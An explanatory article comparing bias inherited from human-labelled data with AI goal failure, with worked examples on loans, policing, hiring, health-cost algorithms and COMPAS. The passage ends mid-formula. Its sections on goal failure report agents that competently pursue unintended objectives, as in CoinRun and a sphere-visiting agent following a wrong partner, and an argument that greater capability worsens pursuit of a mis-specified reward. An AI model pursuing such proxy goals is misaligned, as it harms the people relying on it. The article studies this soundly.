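# Human bias in training data and AI goal failure: whether they are separate dangers and how they relate

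## What are inherited bias and goal failure?

Most current AI systems learn from material that people supply, such as a bank's loan records, photographs that someone has sorted, or people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. A system may repeat the mistakes and prejudices of the people behind that material, which is called inherited bias. It may also learn to pursue very well an objective that nobody wanted, which is called goal failure. Research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on inherited bias. Goal failure is mainly studied in AI alignment, the field that tries to make systems pursue what their designers intend.

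In 2017 John Giannandrea, then head of AI at Google, contrasted the two dangers. "The real safety question, if you want to call it that," he said before a company conference, was that AI systems will be biased if people give them biased data. He objected to the assumption that AI would leap to a superintelligent system that makes humans obsolete, and he saw "no technological basis" for thinking this imminent. MIT Technology Review reported his remarks under a stronger headline, *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger*. Will Knight, who wrote the article, said that distorted algorithms in medicine and criminal justice mattered more than killer robots "at least for now". Richard Socher (2019) drew the same contrast in *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is*, without a similar qualification in the title.

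Giannandrea's objection was mostly about timing. A forecast that superintelligence is far off does little to settle whether biased data and wrong objectives are different problems, and goal failure does not require superintelligence, since it occurs in agents that play simple video games. People still tend to treat the two separately. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered. They present this as a decision about scope and do not argue that bias and goal failure are unrelated.

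### Learning from labels, learning from rewards

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Suppose a bank wants one to predict which loan applicants will repay. It collects 1,000 old loans as examples. Each example has inputs (income, length of employment, missed payments) and a label, which is the answer attached to it (repaid or defaulted). The developer then picks a form of rule with adjustable numbers, called weights. A very simple rule multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and predicts repayment if the total is high enough.

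At first the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how far the rule's answers are from the labels:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for all the weights, f_θ for the rule with those weights, x_i for the inputs of example i, y_i for its label and n for the number of examples. In the simplest version, the penalty ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a rule that gets 80 of the 1,000 loans wrong has a loss of 0.08. Developers usually prefer a smoother penalty that grows with the rule's confidence in a wrong answer. A tiny change in a weight then produces a tiny change in the loss, so the training procedure can calculate which way to adjust the weight. The procedure adjusts all the weights, measures the loss again, and repeats until the loss stops falling. The result is a fitted rule,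 which the bank applies to new applicants.

The term y_i in that formula is the label, which is whatever somebody entered in the bank's records. No other term refers to what the borrower actually did. If the entries are systematically wrong, the rule with the lowest loss will be wrong in the same way, and the loss will not show the error.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward instead of with a list of right answers. The system, usually called an agent, takes an action in some state, arrives in a new state and receives a number as its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) writes the reward as a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which maps a state, an action and the next state to a score. Training makes actions that lead to high scores more probable. In CoinRun, a video game used in the paper, the agent gets 10 points for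 reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Nobody labels a jump as correct, but the agent learns to jump over obstacles because attempts in which it dies before reaching the coin score nothing.

A reward-trained agent can learn behaviour that no person demonstrated or thought of, which is a large part of the method's appeal. It also generates much of its own training data, because the situations it encounters depend on what it does.

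The language models behind chatbots go through both kinds of training. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers first have a model learn patterns from enormous amounts of text or other data, and later reward it for desirable outputs. Some rewards come from answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Others are built from labels that record human preferences, often through a reward model, which is a second model that learns from people's ratings and then scores the first one's outputs.

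*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods as a search for a function f: X → Y, in which training chooses among candidate functions by their score on the training data. For a classifier, X holds the inputs and Y the labels. For an agent, X holds states or histories of observations and Y holds actions. At this level of abstraction, the loan classifier and the coin-collecting agent are the same kind of object.

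### Two senses of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, which leans in one direction and does not average out. In ordinary speech, the word means unfair treatment of a group. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) covers both meanings by defining bias as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, such as the true rate in a population, or it can be moral or legal, and a prediction that meets one standard may not meet another. The paper describes a case in which developers might skew their data on purpose. If health care is now distributed unjustly, an algorithm that allocates care could learn from data showing the distribution people ought to have, which would introduce a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one.

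The bank example shows that data can be statistically biased without putting either group at a disadvantage. Suppose the bank's customers fall into two groups, 90 per cent of each group repay, and a software fault records one in ten repaid loans as a default, whoever the borrower is. The records then show 81 per cent repayment for both groups, and a classifier that fits them closely will underestimate repayment by about nine percentage points in each group.

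Suppose instead that the records are accurate, and that the first group repays 90 per cent of its loans and the second 80 per cent because employers have long paid the second group less for the same work. The classifier predicts both rates correctly, and a statistician would find no error in it. But the bank still turns away more of the second group, so people whom employers underpaid now find it harder to borrow as well. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls this societal bias. The paper gives the example of crime data with no measurement error, which would be free of statistical bias but not normative bias, because crime rates reflect social arrangements, including decisions about what counts as a crime.

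The two kinds of bias often occur together. Mitchell and colleagues point out that immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, outside banks. Records that count only formal loans therefore understate how reliably those borrowers repay, a measurement error that disadvantages one group. The debate over which sense of bias should take priority continues. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) supports the structural side. It uses "gender bias" to mean the amplification of existing discrimination as well as statistical error, with an algorithm of the Austrian employment service as the example.

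Inherited bias is a systematic distortion in a system's behaviour caused by flaws in the data or labels people supplied. A measured gap between groups (a disparity) does not establish inherited bias unless someone traces it to those flaws, since it can have other causes. The bank with accurate records is a borderline case, because whether its data count as flawed depends on the standard one picks. General-purpose models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes much of their bias to training sets that over-represent English-speaking and Western cultures, and acknowledges that harmful stereotypes can be hard to distinguish from accurate knowledge of the world.

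### Two routes to a wrong goal

A misspecified objective is one that differs from what its designers wanted. Training may work perfectly, but the agent gets better at raising a number that is a poor proxy for what the designers cared about.

Goal misgeneralisation is stranger because the feedback is correct throughout training. The agent learns a goal that fits this feedback but differs from the intended goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it was somewhere else. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as capably as before. The intended objective was to get the coin, but the agents acted as if the objective was to move right, which is called their behavioural objective. Training had not distinguished the two objectives because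 moving right had always led to the coin.

If the designers had wanted the agent to collect coins but had rewarded it for reaching the end of the level, it could have run past the coin in the same way, and that would be a misspecified objective. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the reward was, because the agent's play would look the same in both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper that discusses both problems, adds that they can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises it badly.

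Goal failure covers both routes, and competence is part of the definition. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which was a failure but not a goal failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the penalties. Its skill made the result worse than doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. A "goal" here need not involve any inner desire. Under their definition, the behaviour only has to be consistent with performing some unintended task well.

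Unhelpfully, some of this literature calls goal failure "bias" too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow the statistician's decomposition

error = bias² + variance

and read bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance as inconsistency from one attempt to the next. They then split bias into two parts. One is the gap between the objective used in training and the objective the designers intended, which is misspecification. The other is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, which would take in goal misgeneralisation along with duller shortcomings. A model can score high on this kind of bias without a trace of prejudice in its data.

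### Four ways the dangers could be distinct

Inherited bias and goal failure may be separate dangers in some respects but not in others. Lung cancer and heart disease, for example, can both be caused by smoking but need different treatments. The most important comparisons are where each danger comes from, how it causes harm, whether it grows as AI becomes more capable, and how it can be remedied.

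The source of the fault only partly separates inherited bias from goal failure. Inherited bias comes, by definition, from what people recorded or judged. The CoinRun agent's failure seems to have a different source, since the agent learned from no human records and its reward was correct. But choosing what to reward is also a human judgement, and the people who rate chatbots' answers have the same prejudices as anybody else. Some cases are hard to classify as either, such as a health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it.

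The two problems may be less distinct in mechanism, the path from the fault to the bad behaviour, than a simple contrast between classifiers and agents implies. In that contrast, a classifier copies the pattern in its labels, while an agent searches for whatever scores well and may find something that was in nobody's data. The common frame that Shah and colleagues use challenges this contrast. Langosco and colleagues also note that goal misgeneralisation can resemble a familiar fault in classifiers, reliance on a feature that predicts the label in training but stops predicting it afterwards. They still see a difference, because in reinforcement learning one can formally separate what an agent has learned about how its environment works from what it has learned about what earns reward, which is difficult to do in classifiers.

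The comparison most relevant to Giannandrea's claim is how each harm changes as systems become more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan by using one component to predict the outcomes of their actions and a reward model to judge those outcomes. It argues that if the reward model is systematically wrong, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues similarly expect that where designers have specified the objective badly, the resulting error will dominate as greater capability removes other errors. Greater capability could make inherited bias either worse or better. A stronger learner may reproduce skewed labels more faithfully, but it may also make fewer of the mistakes that come from having seen few examples of some group.

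How inherited bias and goal failure relate matters for choosing remedies and for the dispute over which danger deserves money and attention first. The bank can correct its records, whereas the CoinRun agent had no false record to correct. Training on levels with the coin in varied places helped the agent, and that is fairly close to the usual advice to draw data from a wider population. Danks and London doubt that even algorithmic bias has a single cure, and Mitchell and colleagues allow that societal bias may have no technical solution.

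## How does human bias pass from data and labels into a classifier?

Collecting more data can correct a classifier's bias when the cause is a shortage of examples, but not when the new labels carry the same prejudice as the old ones. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women than in men. She adds the records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker trains a model to pick out suitable lab technicians from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely recommends women. Adding many more women to his data changes nothing, because their ratings are prejudiced too.

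Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. Three concern the data: historical bias (the problem of the bank with accurate records), representation bias (too few examples of some people) and measurement bias (inputs or labels that misstate what they are supposed to measure). The other four arise after data collection, when developers build, test or deploy a model. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, still uses most of these categories.

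### The routes in

Even if every label is correct, a classifier can be biased because its training data underrepresents some people. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. About 45 per cent of the photographs came from the United States, and most of the rest came from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 1 per cent came from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that classifiers trained on ImageNet do worse at recognising a "bridegroom" when the photograph comes from Pakistan or India.

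A perfectly proportional sample can have a similar effect. If pregnant people are 5 per cent of the adults a medical model is meant for, they will also be 5 per cent of a faithful sample, which may be too few to learn from. In an earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish this from statistical selection bias, in which the training distribution differs from the true one. The effect of having few examples of a group also depends on how much that group differs from the rest. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, give the example of an employer with only a few older staff who excel at a job. If their credentials differ from those of the many younger staff who also excel, the model will probably learn to value the younger people's credentials and miss the older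 people's.

When people talk about biased data, they usually have prejudiced raters in mind. Training treats the examples as correct, as Barocas and Selbst note, so if an employer has rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed no better, a model trained on those ratings can learn to do the same. St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that a member of staff, Dr Franglen, had developed to save work. The school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies in how staff chose. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. A government answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* records that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

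Barocas and Selbst point out that a model can learn bias even when its data doesn't include race or sex. If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on its hiring decisions can learn to give graduates of those colleges lower scores.

Developers sometimes cannot observe the quantity that matters, so they use a proxy label. Medical models use "diagnosed with the condition" for "has the condition", and models for the courts use arrest for crime. A proxy can introduce bias even when every record is accurate. Suresh and Guttag note that police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same amount of crime produces more arrests there, and the proxy overstates one group's offending relative to another's. Diagnosis can understate how common a condition is in some groups, when doctors miss it more often in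 those patients. The choice of proxy may matter more than any individual entry, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. Barocas and Selbst make the same point about employers, who must define a "good" worker in measurable terms before a computer can find one. Reasonable people will define it differently, and some definitions exclude far more members of a protected group than others.

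Some cases never get a label. A bank finds out whether a person repays only if it lends to them, and a firm finds out whether someone is productive only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The people who made the earlier decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, so their prejudices affect who is in the training data even if every recorded outcome is correct.

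The last route is feedback, in which a system's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. Suresh and Guttag describe factories that count workers' errors. Managers will find more errors at a site they watch more closely, and they may then watch it more closely still. Suppose workers at two sites make errors in 10 per cent of items, and an inspector checks 600 items at the first site and 400 at the second. He finds 60 errors at the first and 40 at the second. If a system then divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to the errors found, it will again assign 600 and 400, and the false difference between the sites will persist indefinitely. If it instead moves 100 checks each month to the site with more recorded errors, the second site will have no checks after four months, and all newly recorded errors will come from the first.

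### What a classifier learns from wrong labels

The damage from faulty labels can be calculated. Suppose raters mark job applicants as suitable (1) or unsuitable (0). Take all the applicants who look alike in the data, and let p be the proportion who are truly suitable. The raters wrongly mark a fraction b of the suitable applicants as unsuitable, and a fraction a of the unsuitable ones as suitable. The proportion who receive the label 1 is then

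P(label = 1) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

The first term counts suitable applicants whom the raters judged suitable, and the second counts unsuitable applicants whom they also judged suitable. The classifier isn't given p. If it is flexible and has plenty of data and a standard smooth loss function, it will give these applicants a score equal to the proportion judged suitable, because any other score has a higher loss.

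Suppose the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5. With perfect labels, all applicants with p = 0.6 get an interview. Now suppose the raters reject 30 per cent of the suitable people in one group and make no other mistakes, so that b = 0.3 and a = 0 for that group. Applicants in that group with p = 0.6 now score 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and don't get an interview, while equally promising applicants from the other group still score 0.6 and do. Anyone in the affected group needs a true probability of at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, to reach the cut-off.

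Compare this with raters who are careless but impartial, and who get 20 per cent of labels wrong in both directions and in both groups. The score is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and everybody still gets an interview. When a and b are both equal to some error rate e, the formula rearranges to

P(label = 1) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random error pulls every score towards 0.5, but it cannot move a score across 0.5 unless the raters are wrong at least half the time. A firm with a different cut-off has less protection from these errors. At a cut-off of 0.58, for example, these applicants would lose their interviews because of the careless labels, in both groups alike.

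The careless raters made more mistakes than the prejudiced ones, getting 20 per cent of all labels wrong. The prejudiced raters mislabelled 30 per cent of the suitable people in one group, who made up 60 per cent of it, and nobody in the other. That is 18 per cent of the first group's labels, or 9 per cent of all labels if the groups are of equal size. The proportion of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do, and whether the errors lean in one direction for one group matters much more.

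The example assumes that the classifier can tell the groups apart. If it could not, and the groups were the same size, it would average their labels and give everyone 0.51. Both groups would narrowly pass, and the effect of the raters' prejudice would be spread across everyone. In practice, other inputs often reveal a person's group, as the names of colleges do in Barocas and Selbst's example.

More data of the same kind brings the classifier's estimate closer to the wrong number. With 100 labelled applicants from the affected group, the proportion marked suitable is typically within about five percentage points of 0.42. With 10,000, it is typically within half a point. A small sample could put the group above the cut-off by luck, but a very large one almost certainly won't. Suresh and Guttag explain this by treating data collection as a series of steps. One step selects people from a population,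 and another turns a quality such as suitability into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes only the selection step, so every additional person still goes through the faulty measurement.

The usual test will not reveal the fault either. Developers normally check a classifier against labelled data held back from training, but the same raters labelled that data too. Suppose it includes 1,000 applicants from the affected group, of whom 600 are suitable but only 420 are labelled suitable. A classifier that rejects all of them agrees with 580 labels, so its measured accuracy is 58 per cent, while one that accepts all of them scores 42 per cent. In fact, the first is right about 400 people and the second about 600, so a developer who relied on the test would choose the worse classifier. To find the fault, a developer needs labels from another source, such as how people later performed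 in the job.

### Bias in, bias out?

The label-error formula seems to support the common saying "bias in, bias out". Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that flawed data frequently let it inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, agree that this can happen, but they prove that for one common kind of training, the more prejudiced the people who produced the data were, the more the algorithm favours the group they were prejudiced against.

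Their main example is police searches. An officer sees some facts about a pedestrian that go into the records (age, place, time of day) and others that usually don't, such as nervous behaviour. The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c on each search. A prejudiced officer gains an extra τ from searching an African American. This officer therefore searches a white pedestrian when the probability of contraband is at least c, and an African American when it is at least c − τ. A data scientist later trains an algorithm on the recorded facts, including race, to predict who is carrying contraband.

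The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that labels are selective, since nobody learns what an unsearched person was carrying. The second is that officers are what economists call taste-based discriminators, meaning they act as if searching one group brought them an extra reward, and so apply a lower threshold for searching that group. The third is that officers have useful information that the data scientist lacks.

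An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose a group of African American pedestrians look identical in the records. From their behaviour, officers correctly judge that a third have a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 30 per cent chance and a third have a 50 per cent chance, so the true average is 30 per cent. Suppose also that a search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding contraband is above 40 per cent.

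| Extra payoff τ | Whom officers search | Contraband rate among people searched | Proportion of everyone searched | Searches that find contraband, as a proportion of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The riskiest third | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.15 | The riskier two thirds | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.4 | Everyone | 30% | 100% | 30% |

Unprejudiced officers search only the riskiest third, so an algorithm trained on their searches predicts a 50 per cent risk for everyone with these recorded features. This is a large overestimate, because the data don't record the behaviour that led officers to pick the people they searched. As officers become more prejudiced against African Americans, they search those who gave them less reason for suspicion, so the contraband rate among those searched falls, and the algorithm's prediction falls with it. Officers treat similar white pedestrians as in the top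 row throughout, so the prediction for them stays at 50 per cent. If the police then searched anyone with a predicted risk of 45 per cent or more, they would search the white pedestrians but not the African Americans.

Rambachan and Roth's proof generalises this. Among people of one race with the same recorded features, the officer's estimate of each person's risk is the group average plus a personal remainder, based on what only the officer can see. The officer searches people whose remainder is above a threshold. An algorithm trained on the searches learns the average risk plus the mean remainder of the people searched. Prejudice lowers the threshold for African Americans, which adds people with smaller remainders, so the mean remainder falls or stays the same. The threshold for white pedestrians does not depend on τ, so their predictions do not change.

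The data scientist could easily have trained the algorithm to predict the officers' decision to search instead, using everyone they stopped. This prediction rises with prejudice from 33 per cent to 100 (fourth column of the table). Another option is to count everyone unsearched as innocent and predict whether a search found contraband. This prediction rises too (last column). Rambachan and Roth prove that the algorithm inherits the prejudice in both cases. The officers' prejudice now affects the label, whereas before it affected only which people were in the sample.

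These alternatives are common. Rambachan and Roth cite work on hiring algorithms that use the human decision as the label and medical applications that treat a missing outcome as negative. The co-worker with the biased ratings was in a similar position. So "bias in, bias out" describes much actual practice, though it is false as a general law.

The word "reversal" can also suggest a fairer outcome than the theorem supports. The theorem compares algorithms trained on data from more and less prejudiced policing, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the algorithm is fair at any particular level of prejudice. In the bottom row of the table, the prediction for African Americans is accurate only because the police searched every one of them, including the 70 per cent who were carrying nothing.

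The argument also applies to hiring, where prejudice produces fewer labels instead of more. A manager who sets a higher bar for African Americans hires only those who impress in ways the records don't capture. They do well in the job, so an algorithm trained on employees' performance rates African American applicants highly. The more prejudiced the manager, the less accurate the algorithm's predictions for the group, but the error is in the group's favour. By the same reasoning, a manager who sets a lower bar for some group produces data that count against it.

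Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people that had led to a search, so that the outcome was known. They trained a model on one part of these data to predict contraband, using the recorded features and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then applied it to the other part and treated people below a certain predicted risk as if they had never been searched. By varying this cut-off for each race, they created data sets in which African Americans made up 80 to 95 per cent of searches, while the total number of searches stayed the same. They then trained new models without the officers' reasons, so that those reasons stood in for the unrecorded information.

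The results matched the theorems' predictions. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model trained on contraband among people searched placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. This supports the mathematics, since the effects appeared in finite data with an ordinary statistical method. It is weaker evidence about real policing, because Rambachan and Roth programmed the simulated officers to follow the threshold rule. The simulation cannot establish that New York's officers discriminated in that way.

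The paper acknowledges other limits. Its model assumes that the outcome of a search is recorded without bias, so it does not cover officers who fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore evidence they find on white people. It also assumes that the data scientist does not try to correct for selection. The results might differ if officers act on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. The theorem still holds when officers make random mistakes, provided the mistakes are unrelated to the person's actual risk and satisfy a technical condition. It might not hold if race is removed from the inputs. If the remaining features reveal race perfectly, nothing changes, but if they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

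A firm might prefer an algorithm that inherits prejudice to one that reverses it, even if the firm itself is impartial. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) models an impartial firm that has to learn from a prejudiced manager's hiring data. Below a certain level of prejudice, the firm earns more on average with the algorithm that reverses the prejudice. Above that level, it earns more with the one that passes the prejudice on. If the model is right, firms have the strongest commercial incentive to reproduce discrimination where it was worst. A likely reason is that a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group, so an algorithm that learns from those hires becomes far too optimistic about the rest of the group.

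### Biased data or biased programmers?

People also blame the engineers, since a more diverse or less prejudiced team might notice and correct problems in the data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this in a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were on a university training course, and 60 were freelancers. Each wrote an algorithm to predict people's scores in a mathematics test from the biographical details on a job application. They applied their algorithms to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

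Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data with realistic sample selection problems. An earlier abstract of *Biased Programmers?* calls this sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. The second group received representative data. The other two received the biased data, one with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other with both the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for sample selection. The researchers also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

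Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed little implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. Diversity did help when predictions were averaged. Two men's prediction errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled out more error than averaging two men's.

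The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce their systematic bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. However, most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

This is good evidence that well-meaning programmers seldom correct for a bad sample, at least within one assignment. It provides less evidence about prejudiced raters, because the labels in the experiment were standardised test scores and the fault was in which people had been included. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to the setting.

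The experiment and Rambachan and Roth's work both concern selection into the data, but their results point in opposite directions. Rambachan and Roth's manager hires only outstanding members of the group he dislikes, which makes the group look better than it is. A sample of people who fit the stereotype would do the reverse. If it over-represents men who are good at maths and women who are bad at it, an algorithm will learn an exaggerated difference between men and women. To predict which group will lose, one therefore has to know which people entered the data because of prejudice, not just that prejudice influenced the selection.

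### When a classifier makes the bias worse

A classifier can also produce a larger disparity than the one in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. The applicants with p = 0.6 are an example. The prejudiced raters approved 60 per cent of the suitable-looking applicants in one group and 42 per cent of those in the other, a gap of 18 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the firm interviewed all of these applicants in the first group and none in the second, because a yes-or-no rule has to treat everyone with the same score alike. Better inputs would reduce the effect by letting the classifier separate stronger applicants from weaker ones within each group.

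How developers train a model can also amplify bias, an effect Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. One example they describe is pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it takes less computation to run. A 2020 study by Hooker and colleagues found that pruning widened the gap in performance between common and under-represented kinds of example. A model with limited capacity retains information about the most frequent features at the expense of rarer ones. A 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a similar effect from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any individual in its data. It does this partly by limiting the influence of unusual examples, which are more likely to come from people in under-represented groups.

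In these studies, developers made a model smaller or more private, and its accuracy fell for people who were already scarce in the data. This could happen without anyone mislabelling data or being prejudiced. The data still mattered, since Suresh and Guttag suggest that a more balanced sample could help prevent the harm. But the extra disparity came from what the developers chose to optimise, which makes it harder to describe these classifiers as simply copying the people they learned from.

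## What has been found in deployed classifiers?

Outsiders who test a deployed classifier can measure a disparity in its decisions, but they can usually only guess at the cause because they can't see what the classifier learned from. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, describe this as a key constraint on research into algorithmic bias. They obtained the inputs, scores, labels and later medical records for an algorithm that an American hospital was using on its patients, so they could trace a disparity to its source. Most of the other well-known cases have either a measured disparity with no established cause or a plausible cause that no outsider has been able to check.

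### Health costs and health needs

The algorithm picked out patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

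Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Even so, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

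The researchers found the explanation in the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. The developer had chosen the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and the algorithm predicted this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. A score is calibrated if people who receive it have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. This one was roughly calibrated for costs, so an auditor who checked it only against costs would have found little wrong.

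But costs differ between the two groups even when patients are equally sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on those who were Black. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but they had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

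An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. The bills could all be correct, unlike the raters' labels in the label-error formula.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above a threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No hospital enrolled patients this way, and the researchers measured need in the simulation only by the number of chronic conditions.

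The best evidence that the label was responsible comes from a further experiment. The researchers trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and excluded race, but each predicted a different label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm rated most at risk.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
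|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The algorithms differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, and each did reasonably well on outcomes it had not been trained to predict. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have defended any of the three labels.

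The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy label. If Black patients get less care for the same illness, their records may understate how sick they are, in which case the true disparity would be larger than the study measured.

Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

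The researchers took their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version of the product, and the researchers took no payment for the collaboration.

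### Rearrest and the COMPAS dispute

The health algorithm was fair by one measure and unfair by another because the two measures used different outcomes, cost and illness. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions, both sides used the same outcome, rearrest. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

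Both claims can be true at once. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants. The police later rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Suppose that, in each group, a score marks as high risk 60 per cent of the people who will be rearrested, and that 60 per cent of all the people it marks as high risk are rearrested.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
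| Marked high risk and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Marked high risk but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A high-risk mark means the same thing in both groups, which is the kind of fairness Northpointe defended. Yet someone in the first group who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to receive that mark, which is the unfairness ProPublica reported. The general relationship is

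FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

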